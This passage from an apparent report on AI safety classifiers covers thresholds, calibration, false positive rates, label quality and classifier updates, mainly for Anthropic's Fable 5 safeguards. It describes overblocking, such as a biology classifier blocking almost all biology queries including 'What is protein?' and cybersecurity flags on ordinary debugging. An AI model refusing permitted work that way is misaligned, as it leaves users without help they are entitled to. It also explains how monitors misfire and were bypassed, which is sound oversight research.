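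Splitting a suite by type of request makes it more informative. HateCheck-PL is a set of 3,815 short texts that each test one feature of hateful or harmless language. The *Baszta* classifier's hate detector was right 93% of the time on swearing without hatred, but only 48% to 61% of the time on texts that quote hateful language to condemn it. A set of ordinary debugging requests could similarly be used to measure how often a cybersecurity classifier flags people like the programmer. The results would not explain why the programmer was flagged, but they would show whether such flags are rare or common.

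### What a "safe" label measures

All of these error rates are calculated as if the labels were correct. At the same thresholds, the *Baszta* classifier had a false positive rate of 10% on one benchmark and 86% on another. The rate was 5.5% on text that is safe under the classifier's own categories.

Górski and colleagues' classifier flagged 86% of the harmless posts in BAN-PL, a collection of posts from a Polish social network. These are posts that moderators had not removed, and many are full of swearing and insults. The labels follow a coherent rule, but they record moderators' decisions, whereas the classifier had learned to detect offensive language. Górski and colleagues do not dismiss the benchmark, because a rival classifier flagged only 23% of the same posts and achieved a better F1.

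Labels can also correlate with an irrelevant feature. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (Barrios and Barrios, 2026) examines six benchmarks that ask main models to judge whether a pictured situation is safe. In one of them, the unsafe pictures tend to be larger. A rule that labels a picture unsafe only if its longest side exceeds 640 pixels is right 82.3% of the time. The rule matched or beat six of seven commercial models, and only Claude Opus 5.5 did better. A score of 82% on this benchmark therefore need not reflect any understanding of danger, although the result doesn't show that the models used image size. On a corrected subset that the researchers released, the size rule does no better than chance.

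Developers sometimes respond to a poor score by disputing the labels. *HaloGuard 1.0* reviewed 1,420 cases in which its classifier disagreed with a benchmark, and concluded that the label was wrong in 77% of the apparent misses but only 3% of the apparent false alarms. Some of this is surely right, because public benchmarks contain plenty of bad labels. But the review used the developers' own constitution to judge each case. If that constitution permits things that a benchmark's policy forbids, the classifier will seem to miss them, and the review will count the labels as wrong. An inspector would want to know which written policy the labels follow before accepting either the benchmark's numbers or the review's.

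Human labellers can agree closely when they share a policy. In Young's study, their agreement on the 145 new prompts was 0.89 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Models are less dependable as labellers, at least outside the languages they handle best. The *HaloGuard 1.0* team used a language model to check that translated harmful prompts had kept their meaning. In a trial with Amharic, the model rejected 29 of 30 translations that manual review had found accurate. The team switched the check off for several African languages.

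Even a few wrong labels limit how accurately a large test suite can measure a classifier's miss rate. If 1% of 3,000 examples labelled harmful are harmless, a perfect classifier will allow those 30 and appear to miss 1%. The suite can't support a claim that the miss rate is under 0.1% until someone has checked by hand the cases where the classifier and the labels disagree. A classifier with no apparent misses on such a suite would have repeated the labellers' mistakes, which should make an inspector suspect that it was trained on the same labels.

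### Private suites held by someone else

The usual way to prevent contamination is to keep the test secret. Kaur recommends that independent bodies hold test sets under controlled access. A developer that has never had the examples cannot train on them, even by accident. The holder also has to replace the examples regularly. As *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out, a contamination check can find past leaks but can't guarantee that a test set will stay clean. A check can also miss past leaks. The search that exposed the PL-Guard problem looked for identical text, so it would have missed a paraphrase.

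Running the test can leak the examples. *Toward a theory of Evaluability* (2026) repeats a warning from earlier researchers that test data reaches developers through web crawling and calls to closed commercial systems. Keeping the examples secret prevents crawling, but an outside tester normally has to send them to a commercial classifier to test it. Anthropic, for example, keeps Fable 5 traffic for 30 days. The tester can run an openly available classifier on its own machines, but for a closed one it needs either an agreement with the developer or enough examples to use each only once.

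Replacing the examples makes results harder to compare over time. If recall falls from 95% on last year's suite to 92% on this year's, the classifier may have got worse or the new examples may be harder. Running the old and new versions of the classifier on the same new examples would show whether the classifier got worse, provided the old version is still available.

With those precautions, a private suite deals with contamination reasonably well, but the other problems remain. The outside body usually lacks the developer's live traffic, so it is less able than the developer to judge whether its examples resemble real use. Writing enough prompts is also difficult. Young's new set had 145, but supporting a claim of "under 0.1%" takes 3,000 independent harmful prompts, which must be replaced every time they leak. Few people are qualified to write such prompts about chemical weapons, and the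 finished collection would be dangerous to store.

Secrecy also makes bad labels harder to find. Barrios and Barrios could discover the image-size shortcut because they had the benchmark's files. With a private suite, the developer and the public have to trust the holder's labels. The holder could publish each batch after retiring it, so that others can check the labels and correct the published error rates. That would work for hate speech or ordinary debugging requests, but hardly for weapons.

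## The threshold as a number that can be read and moved

Changing a classifier's threshold changes its verdicts without changing its scores. *FlexGuard* (2026) describes a classifier that rates text from 0 to 100, and suggests flagging text that scores at least 20 under a strict policy, 40 under a moderate one and 60 under a loose one. Text that scores 50 would be flagged under the strict and moderate policies but not the loose one.

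Guard models that answer with a word also have a score. Before such a model writes "safe" or "unsafe", it gives each word a number $z$, which is higher for likelier words. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, turn the two numbers into a score:

$$\text{score} = \frac{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}{e^{z_{\text{safe}}} + e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}$$

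Taking the more likely word amounts to a threshold of 0.5, which is a convention and often a poor one. In tests on Southeast Asian languages, *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) found that two well-known guard models had their best F1 at a threshold of about 0.1.

Lowering a threshold can only add flags, so recall and the false positive rate rise together. Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, measured this at Apple with a classifier that writes out its reasoning before each verdict. These are its averages over nine safety test sets:

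| False positive rate | Recall |
|---|---|
| 15.3% (threshold of 0.5) | 76.9% |
| 5% | 46.0% |
| 3% | 32.2% |
| 1% | 13.8% |

Anyone who quotes the 76.9% without the 15.3% has left out half the result. Anthropic gave both halves for a newer monitoring method, in which Claude Fable 5 assesses its own conversations. At a 1% false positive rate, it flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, according to Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*. (That recall is relative to the other classifier's verdicts, so it doesn't count harmful conversations that both missed.)

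The steep fall in the Apple results is partly due to reasoning. Without reasoning, recall at a 1% false positive rate was 40.0%. Reasoning tends to push scores to the extremes. In one example, a harmless input went from 9% "unsafe" to 99% as the text unfolded. Na (2026) found in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* that 99.8% of another reasoning classifier's scores were practically 0 or 1, which leaves almost no room to adjust a threshold. Giving reasons may therefore make a classifier harder to tune, even if it makes its decisions easier to understand.

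Trained-in refusals normally have no single threshold to adjust, but developers can add one. In *Refusal Tokens*, Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) trained a model to begin each answer with a marker for refusing or responding, then set a threshold on the probability of the refusal marker. This requires training the main model with the markers.

### What a score of 0.8 means

A score between 0 and 1 looks like a probability, but it is one only if the classifier is calibrated. Of all the inputs that a calibrated classifier scores at 0.8, about 80% break the rule. The usual measure of how far a classifier falls short is the expected calibration error. A tester sorts the verdicts into $M$ groups by how confident the classifier was, and compares the average confidence in each group with the share of verdicts that were right:

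$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\big|$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of verdicts in group $m$ and $N$ is the total. Liu and colleagues measured nine open guard models on 12 datasets, and every one had an average error above 10%. Several gave most of their verdicts with 90% to 100% confidence, far more than their accuracy justified. The researchers left out commercial moderation services such as Google's Perspective because their scores can't simply be read as probabilities.

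Some newer classifiers do better. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) reports an average error of 8.75% for its own classifier and 13.84% for Qwen3Guard. Na's own classifier, which gives no reasons, had an error of 4.3% on a different benchmark, and rescaling its scores with a single constant reduced this to 1.5%.

Overconfidence comes largely from training, which rewards a classifier for pushing the scores of harmful examples towards 1 and harmless ones towards 0, even when it already classifies them correctly. Lek and colleagues also found that many guard models give near-certain scores whenever a suspicious phrase appears, regardless of the rest of the text.

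The share of harmful inputs matters too, and better training can't remove that problem. Suppose a classifier is perfectly calibrated on a test suite that is half harmful. On traffic with a harmful share of $\pi$, a score of $s$ corresponds to these odds that the input breaks the rule:

$$\frac{s}{1-s} \times \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

On the test suite, a score of 0.8 means odds of four to one that an exchange is harmful. If only one exchange in 100,000 is harmful, the same score means odds of about one to 25,000, assuming that the kinds of harmful and harmless inputs stay the same and only their proportions change. Lek and colleagues point out that the real proportion is often unknown when someone has to choose the threshold.

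A threshold can still work with badly calibrated scores, because verdicts depend only on which inputs score above it. A developer can therefore choose the threshold by its measured effect. For *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Anthropic's researchers set thresholds so that a classifier would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real conversations. An inspector learns more from that refusal rate than from the threshold's value.

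### Ten million exchanges a day

Precision drops much further when harmful requests make up far less than 1% of traffic. The table illustrates this for a service that handles 10 million exchanges a day, 100 of them harmful, and a classifier with a recall of 95%. It compares false positive rates of 0.38% and 0.05%, the flag rates that *Constitutional Classifiers++* gives for Anthropic's first system and its successor.

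| | At 0.38% | At 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless exchanges flagged | About 38,000 | About 5,000 |
| Harmful exchanges flagged | 95 | 95 |
| Harmful exchanges missed | 5 | 5 |
| Share of flags that are correct | About 0.25% | About 1.9% |

The classifier interrupts about one harmless exchange in 260 at the higher false positive rate and one in 2,000 at the lower. A single flag is weak evidence in both cases, because only about one flag in 400 is correct at the higher rate and one in 54 at the lower. Suspending accounts based on a flag alone would therefore mostly punish innocent people. At two minutes per flag, checking every flag would take roughly 1,270 hours a day at the higher rate and 170 at the lower.

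The example keeps recall at 95% in both columns, but raising one classifier's threshold would lower it. Anthropic went from 0.38% to 0.05% by building a new system.

### A margin set on purpose

Anthropic said that Fable 5's safety margin meant a cybersecurity request had to look "very clearly safe" to get through. Classifiers are least reliable near the boundary, so setting the boundary well within the range of harmless requests lets fewer harmful ones through. The company also argued that most ways around the classifiers would then unlock only requests from the margin, which are very unlikely to be harmful.

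The margin in biology was even wider. Anthropic says in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it intentionally launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. When a writer at Understanding AI asked "What is protein?", the system fell back to the weaker model.

Anthropic defended this by saying that Fable 5 could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, and that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. A doctor might object that Anthropic chose the release date and left medical users to deal with the consequences, while a biosecurity expert might have wanted the classifier to stay as broad as it was. But they would be arguing about a choice that Anthropic had stated openly and could change. An update in August cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's own testing.

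Anthropic illustrated both margins with a line separating allowed requests from blocked ones. The line is the decision boundary, which depends on both the threshold and the classifier's scores. For the August update, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution and retrained the classifier, which changed the scores. Anthropic didn't mention a threshold in the announcement.

The written policy can change too. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity, partly because the policy now lets users look for software vulnerabilities, though not develop exploits for them. The programmer with the C library would benefit from that change even with the same threshold and classifier. An inspector who sees only the 60% figure can't tell how much of the drop came from the more permissive policy and how much from a classifier that makes fewer mistakes.

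### The same threshold, different scores

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, show that the same threshold can produce a very different false positive rate when the scores it is applied to change. They set a probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the main model with an updated version without changing the probe or threshold. Across 18 comparisons, the false positive rate at least doubled in ten and fell by half or more in one. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%.

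The probe still distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones about as well as before, with its AUC never changing by more than 0.0058. If an update raises every score by the same amount, the ranking stays the same but more harmless prompts end up above the threshold. Anyone checking the configuration would have seen the same threshold before and after. Where the false-positive rate had risen, Shire and Kim could usually bring it back to 1% by rescoring a stored set of harmless prompts and choosing a new threshold.

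New kinds of requests can also change the false positive rate. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) tested a text-similarity check on replies from two AI models. The chosen thresholds flagged none of 192 harmless replies from either model, which by the 3/n rule supports a false positive rate below about 1.6%. On different tasks and source formats, the check flagged 7.8% of one model's harmless replies and 35.9% of the other's.

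A developer can also choose the threshold after seeing the test results. *Safety Sentry* (2026) describes a system that decides whether an AI agent should carry out an action, ask a person first or refuse. The paper reports results at a threshold of 0.68, which gave the lowest sum of two error rates on the same test set. Tuning a single number may improve the reported results only slightly, but measuring the effect requires new examples.

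It is safer to finish the classifier first and then set its threshold on separate data. Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, did this for models that detect phishing emails. They collected scores $s_1$ to $s_n$ for $n$ emails known to be harmless, and compared each new email's score $s$ with them:

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of } s_i \text{ at or above } s}{n+1}$$

Flagging only emails with $p \le 0.01$ keeps the expected false positive rate at or below 1% if new harmless emails come from the same population as the stored ones. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4 for a phishing probability and tuned the threshold in the ordinary way, aiming for 1%, the false positive rate on the test set was 4.0%. Their method reduced it to 0.8%, but recall fell from 93.8% to 87.5%. Claude had used only 11 different scores for all the emails, so few distinct thresholds were possible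 and none gave a rate of exactly 1%.

A system with several classifiers also has several thresholds, which may serve different purposes. For one two-stage design in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the researchers set the first threshold low enough to catch the vast majority of known attacks, which sent about 10% of traffic to the second stage. They set the second threshold so that the larger, second-stage classifier would flag 0.1% of WildChat when running alone. Since the system blocks an exchange only if both stages flag it, its recall can't exceed that of either stage. An inspector who reads only the second threshold would not know about harmful exchanges that the first stage let through.

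### Who should see the exact value

Thresholds kept outside the weights can be treated as part of the written rules. *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering* (Chandrasekaran, 2026) proposes recording them as versioned policy, so that a reviewer can reconstruct the rule behind an old decision and compare it with later ones. The company would still have to decide whom to tell about them.

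Publishing the thresholds would let anyone notice when a company changed one, and would make its choices easier to challenge. The objection is that knowing exactly where a classifier acts would help people evade it. When Anthropic apologised for the hidden safeguard in Fable 5, it said that "visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust", in a statement that Willison reproduced. Anthropic was discussing whether users could see the safeguard at all, but the same concern applies to a threshold.

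The exact value probably wouldn't help an attacker much by itself. Someone who can't see the scores gains little from learning that the threshold is 0.7. For the same reason, publishing it would tell the public very little. It becomes useful together with the scores, and then it is useful to both. (For openly available classifiers there is less to protect, since anyone can run them and look at the scores.)

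This favours giving auditors the thresholds and scores under confidentiality, and publishing the resulting recall and false positive rate, along with the reasons for any safety margin. The public would have to trust the auditors about the exact values, but would still have the figures that matter most to users. Auditors would need the scores as well as the thresholds, because a threshold alone would leave them no better informed than anyone else. Anthropic has promised US government testers early access to its safeguards, though the announcement mentions neither scores nor thresholds.

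## Updating a classifier without retraining the model

Twice in the summer of 2026, Anthropic replaced one of Fable 5's classifiers without changing the main model. This is good evidence for the first half of the fourth premise, that a developer can change a classifier separately from the model.

Anthropic first replaced the classifier in an emergency. On 12 June, three days after launch, the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. By 30 June it had trained a new cybersecurity classifier that, it reported, blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. It restored access to Fable 5 the next day. The new classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and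 debugging.

Some users thought the main model had got worse. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a post on a personal blog, reports that an outside benchmarking firm took a day to show that the weights were the same and that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

Anthropic took more time and care over the second replacement, the retrained biology classifier. The company spent several weeks on the new constitution, which describes harmless uses in detail, and asked internal and outside experts to comment on it. By the announcement on 7 August, flagged biology questions were going to Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8, so the remaining false flags also affected users less than before.

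Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 each changed both the main model and how much the safeguards blocked, so they are weaker evidence on whether a classifier can change by itself.

| Date in 2026 | Change | Main model | Published effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Launch | Fable 5 | Fallback in under 5% of sessions |
| 12 June | Export controls; access suspended | Fable 5 | None |
| 30 June | New cybersecurity classifier | Fable 5 | Over 99% of one reported technique blocked; more false positives in coding |
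| 7 August | Retrained biology classifier | Fable 5 | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks |
| 1 September | New model, looser cybersecurity policy | Fable 5.1 | About 60% fewer cybersecurity false positives |
| 9 November | New model | Fable 5.2 | About 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 |
| 30 November | Pause on general release of new frontier models | None released | None |

(The table leaves out the change to the hidden safeguard on AI development.)

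The programmer with the old C library would have noticed several of these changes. The July classifier was probably even more likely to flag the request than the launch classifier. The September policy helped only because the programmer had the source code. Fable 5.1 still blocks searching for vulnerabilities in compiled programs, a technique Anthropic considers more common among attackers.

### What the percentages leave out

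Only one figure in the table measures how well a classifier catches harmful requests. It covers a single technique, which Anthropic had trained the classifier to block. The other figures count fallbacks, blocks or false positives, any of which can fall whether the classifier misses few harmful requests or many.

Suppose users send 100,000 biology questions, 50 of them harmful, and a very broad classifier flags 95,000, including all 50. Its replacement also catches all 50 but flags only 14,250 questions, 85% fewer. If the replacement missed half of the harmful questions and nothing else changed, it would flag 14,225, which is still 85% fewer after rounding because so few of the questions are harmful.

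For the August update, Anthropic said only that it had checked that the classifier "would still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research, and did not report recall. For Fable 5.2, Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) breaks the 55% fall down into about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks and 40% fewer biology blocks. It also repeats the company's assurance that the safeguards are as robust as before, which may well be true, but the fall in blocks is not evidence of it.

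The September figure is also ambiguous because two news reports describe it differently. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* reported a 60% reduction in false positives. The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 bring improved coding and research capabilities* reported about 60% fewer interventions, which include correct blocks, per session among users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The system card for Fable 5.1 defines false positives as uses that the classifier is not intended to block. Anthropic intended Fable 5's classifiers to catch searches for vulnerabilities, so those blocks count as false positives only if the old classifier is judged by the new policy.

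The system card compares Fable 5.1 with a baseline of Fable 5 at launch, before the July classifier increased the number of false flags by an amount that Anthropic didn't publish. The September and November cybersecurity figures can't be combined into an 84% cut, as two successive cuts of 60% normally could, because the September figure covers only Claude Code, while the November one comes from early testing across three products.

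If an updated classifier blocks fewer requests, an inspector could separate the effect of better judgement from that of a looser policy by running the old and new classifiers on the same requests and labelling each request under both policies. A drop in blocks among requests that both policies permit means fewer false positives. A drop among requests that only the old policy forbids reflects the policy change. A drop among requests that both policies forbid means the new classifier has lower recall.

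Anthropic came fairly close to this in the Fable 5.1 system card, which reports separate tests for several kinds of request. Fable 5.1 blocked fewer searches for vulnerabilities in source code than Fable 5, as intended under the new policy. It also blocked significantly fewer sessions of purely defensive coding, though still more than Opus 5 did. Its recall on a set of harmful cybersecurity requests was at the ceiling, so the September improvement probably did not come only from permitting more.

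Even the gain in defensive coding may be partly due to the policy, which Anthropic credits for it. A classifier makes most of its mistakes on requests close to the line, and moving the line further from ordinary coding leaves fewer ordinary requests there. The ceiling result is reassuring about the requests in that set, but a harder set might still show a loss.

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 share their weights, so comparing their scores gives another measure of how much the classifiers reduce performance. Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. paddo attributes the gap to cybersecurity safeguards acting on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. Users may find the score gap more informative than a flag rate, because a single false flag can spoil a long task.

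### Correcting verdicts without retraining the classifier

A developer can also change a classifier's verdicts without changing its weights. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) adds a small layer around an existing classifier. The layer estimates whether each verdict is wrong under the operator's written policy and reverses those that are probably wrong.

When Llama-Guard-3, one of the three classifiers they tested, reaches a verdict, its internal activity at that point is a list of 4,096 numbers, $z$. The layer reads this list with one of two probes. One handles exchanges that the classifier passed and the other handles exchanges that it blocked, because a pass can only be wrong by missing something harmful and a block can only be wrong by stopping something harmless. For a verdict $v$, the probe computes

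$$e_v = \sigma(w_v \cdot z + b_v)$$

where $w_v$ and $b_v$ are numbers learned from labelled examples and $\sigma$ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. After a calibration step, $e_v$ is the estimated probability that the verdict is wrong. If it exceeds 0.5, the layer reverses the verdict.

According to Sandoval and Topcu, a classifier's own activity can reveal its mistakes because these classifiers are fine-tuned language models, which still register many features of a text that don't affect their verdicts. One experiment supports this explanation. Llama-Guard-3 and another classifier, Beaver, had not learned to flag responses in which an assistant merely agrees to help with something harmful. On one dataset, their recall for this rule was about 12 points lower than for the rules they had learned. The layer reduced the gap to under two points.

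Across three classifiers and two datasets, agreement with the policy rose in all six combinations, and the layer caught between 29% and 81% of the harmful content that the classifiers had missed. Beaver improved most, from 78.7% agreement to 92.0%, but the share of harmless content it blocked went from 1.8% to 8.8%. Over-blocking rose in three of the six combinations and fell in the other three. (A language model applied the written policy to produce the reference labels, so "agreement with the policy" strictly means agreement with that model. It agreed fairly well with human labellers.)

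Sandoval and Topcu then tested whether the layer could keep up with changing requests. In each episode, they fed Llama-Guard-3 traffic and gradually mixed in one of ten kinds of harm absent from the layer's training data. They ran ten episodes for each kind, 100 in total. A monitor tracked the layer's error estimates and raised an alarm when too many looked high.

After an alarm, the probes were retrained on freshly labelled examples, with up to 300 examples per attempt and four attempts per episode. The updated layer passed if, on 300 examples kept out of training, its recall was at most five points below the level before the change and its over-blocking at most five points above. An updated layer passed in 79 of the 100 episodes, typically after 600 labels, and in 87 when given as many labels as the data allowed.

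The figure of 79 overstates the benefit, because only 44 of the accepted updates had higher recall than the layer they replaced, and the median change was 1.4 points. In many episodes the old layer was probably close to the required level already. At the monitor's median first alarm, the new kind of content already made up 11.5% of incoming traffic, so the method would be little use against weapons requests that account for one exchange in 100,000.

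To fix an episode that relabelling could not, Sandoval and Topcu fine-tuned the classifier itself on 480 examples, repeating the process five times with only the random seed changed. Recall rose by 6.3 points on average, but in four of the five runs over-blocking exceeded the limit and the classifier failed the standard. Someone who measured only recall would have deployed a worse classifier, believing it was better. Adding newly fitted probes brought all five classifiers within the standard on a large test set, though one narrowly failed on a fresh set of 300.

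This result comes from one fine-tune of one classifier, with simulated changes in English text, so the four failures in five do not estimate how often updates go wrong in general. The method also requires access to the classifier's internal activity. A customer who sees only scores could use a version of it, but that version caught far fewer of the missed harms. The method also makes the decision record longer, because the same classifier version can give different verdicts depending on which version of the layer is running.

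### Testing an update against the version before it

In software engineering, regression testing means rerunning old tests after every change to check that nothing that used to work has broken. For a classifier, the developer runs the old and new versions on the same held-out suite and checks that any lost recall or added false positives stay within limits written down beforehand.

The gate in Sandoval and Topcu's experiment is a regression test of this kind, and also shows how large such a test has to be. If a classifier has recall $r$ on $n$ independent harmful examples, the standard error of the measurement is

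$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{r(1-r)}{n}}$$

The 300-example gate, which contains both harmful and harmless items, had reported errors of 3 to 7 points and a tolerance of 5 points. With an error of 5 points, an update that had lost 10 points of recall would pass about one time in six, and an update that had lost none would fail about as often. At a recall of 80%, reducing the error to one point takes 1,600 harmful examples.

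Testing both versions on the same examples makes small changes in recall much easier to detect. Suppose that, of those 1,600, the old version catches 20 that the new one misses and misses four that the new one catches. Recall has fallen by one point. Only the 24 disagreements affect the comparison, and its standard error is about $\sqrt{24}/1600$, or 0.3 points, so the loss is very unlikely to be chance. With a different set of 1,600 for each version, the standard error would be 1.4 points, too large to distinguish a one-point loss from chance. The paired test also gives inspectors a list of the 20 requests that only the new version lets through.

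Anthropic followed this practice for at least one test of Fable 5.1, in which an automated attacker tries to get a model's help with cyberattacks. Before the release, Anthropic removed two of the test's tasks, added seven and upgraded the grader. It then reran Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 on the revised test so that their scores would be comparable with Fable 5.1's. Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5.

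Comparisons across different tests can be badly misleading. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that refusals of harmless requests fell by 87% between its first system and the second, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The 0.38% came from the earlier paper. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that a rebuilt version of the older design refused 0.073% of production traffic. Compared with that, the new system's 0.05% is a fall of about a third. Most of the 87% must have come from something other than the new design, perhaps different traffic or a different threshold.

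Regression tests that compare each version only with the previous one can miss a slow decline. Anthropic found Fable 5.1 comparable to Fable 5, and Fable 5.2 as robust as Fable 5.1. If each comparison tolerates a loss of up to five points, four updates could lose almost 20 points without failing a test. Nothing suggests that this happened to Fable, but ruling it out would require comparing each new version with the first version as well as the previous one.

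Sandoval and Topcu found a related problem when they introduced several new kinds of harm one after another. After each repair, the monitor treated the traffic at that point as normal. In two of the five sequences, a later kind of harm (fraud in one, material harm in the other) never set off an alarm. Without an alarm, nobody labelled any examples, so nobody could tell how much had got through.

### Probes and the model they read

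A classifier that reads text can often move from one main model to another unchanged. *Constitutional Classifiers++* compares an older text-based system that guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7 with its replacement, which guarded Claude Opus 4. It makes this comparison despite the different main models, on the grounds that the robustness of the whole system depends mostly on the classifier. Someone should still measure the classifier's errors on the new model's answers, because a new main model writes differently.

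A probe can't move so easily. The one in the same paper estimates the probability of harm as

$$p = \sigma(W \cdot \psi + b)$$

where $\psi$ is a long list of numbers taken from every layer of the main model as it processes a token. Training finds the weights $W$ that best separate harmful from harmless exchanges, given what each position in $\psi$ represents in that particular model.

If the new main model has more layers, the list is longer and the formula can't be computed. If a developer trains a model of the same size from scratch, the formula can be computed, but the result is close to meaningless, because training starts from random numbers and nothing makes position 500 represent the same thing in both models. If the main model has only had some further training, the problem is harder to notice, because most of the structure survives and the old probe still appears to work. But if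 the training shifts the activity by $\delta$, every probe score, before conversion to a probability, moves by $W \cdot \delta$. That may explain the extra false positives that Shire and Kim found with their unchanged probes.

In Anthropic's production system, a change in the probe affects the verdict in two ways. The probe decides which exchanges the larger classifier sees, about 5.5% of traffic in a month-long trial. For those exchanges, the system then combines the two raw scores:

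$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Suppose an update to the main model raises the probe's raw score by 2 on a harmless exchange. The combined raw score rises by 1.1, which could raise the probability from 0.30 to 0.56. With a threshold of 0.5, the system now blocks an exchange it used to allow. The larger classifier and the threshold have not changed, so an inspector who checked only those two would not find the cause.

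Retraining the probe takes little work. The developer runs the labelled exchanges through the new main model, saves its activations and fits new weights. Anthropic's researchers used about a quarter of their training examples and found that more didn't help. Auditing the probe again takes more work. The developer has to measure recall and the false positive rate again, and recheck the threshold for passing exchanges on and the balance between the two scores, because results for the old probe don't carry over even when the training data and the written policy are identical.

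Anthropic accepts this mainly because the system with the probe needs only 3.5% of the computing power of the older design, compared with 27.8% for a two-stage system built only from text classifiers. The paper also presents the system with the probe as more robust, but the live attack results are weak evidence for that. Testers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts on that system and five in 569,000 on the text-only system. At the text-only rate, they would have expected 1.7 in 198,000 attempts, which is close to the one they found. A test on about 7,000 recorded attacks is stronger evidence. The probe and a text classifier did better together than either did alone, apparently because they make different mistakes.

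There is little evidence from other laboratories. Sandoval and Topcu refit their probes whenever they fine-tune the underlying classifier, because fine-tuning changes the activity that the probes read. Their probes read a safety classifier rather than a main model, but probes on a main model depend on it in the same way. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes the first stage of OpenAI's system as a fast classifier that decides whether content is related to biology. If that classifier works from text alone, OpenAI would not have to retrain it for a new main model.

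Because a probe is fitted to a particular model, some of Anthropic's descriptions are hard to interpret. The Fable 5.1 system card says that the model has the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. If those safeguards include a probe, Anthropic may have kept the policy and design but fitted a new probe to Fable 5.1, or it may have reused the probe fitted to Fable 5. An inspector would want to know which, and would want new error rates in either case.

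New models also create work for classifiers that have no probe. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes the reason: the classifiers "were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". The release pause is separate from Anthropic's decision to start training its next model six weeks late, as Scripps News explains in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

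A classifier could keep the same error rates and still fall below such a standard, because each harmful request it misses does more damage when the model is more capable. Anthropic can replace a classifier without changing the model, as it did in June and August, but the reverse isn't true, so it can't rely on the old classifier's test results when it releases a more capable model. Amodei's statement doesn't give a number for the standard, so nobody outside the company can check when the classifiers have met it.

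## Silent changes and whether a past decision can be re-run

Under the fourth premise, an inspector can also go back to an old decision, identify the classifier version that made it, and run that version again. Google's Perspective API is a good test of this claim. It has no main model behind it, so it is as separate as a classifier can be, but nobody outside Google can go back to an earlier version of it.

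### Perspective API

Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched Perspective in 2017 to help websites moderate comments. It scores a short text from 0 to 1 for toxicity, which Jigsaw defines as rudeness, disrespect or unreasonableness likely to drive others out of the conversation. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day. Because it was free and easy to use, researchers also adopted it to measure toxicity. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers that use or study it. Researchers used it to evaluate language models in 61 of those papers and to filter toxic text out of training data in 29.

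Jigsaw retrained the classifier over the years, which made sense because slurs and coded language change. But according to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw offered no way to keep using an old version and published no changelog. It announced some updates in an online group and warned that it could not announce them all.

Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured the effect. They used RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 sentence openings for testing whether language models continue them with toxic text. Its creators had published Perspective's scores from before September 2020. In February 2023 Pozzobon and colleagues sent the same openings to Perspective again. The number scoring above 0.5, the dataset's threshold for "toxic", fell from 21,744 to 11,676. About 10,000 prompts had gone from toxic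 to non-toxic, and 232 had gone the other way. (The paper puts the net fall at 49%, but these counts give 46%.)

Neither the text nor the threshold had changed. The newer classifier may well have been better. Jigsaw's early tests had found that harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" scored as toxic, and correcting mistakes like that would lower many scores. Both sets of scores survive for the 10,000 prompts, so someone could still check by hand which version was right about them, but text that nobody scored in 2020 has no earlier score to compare.

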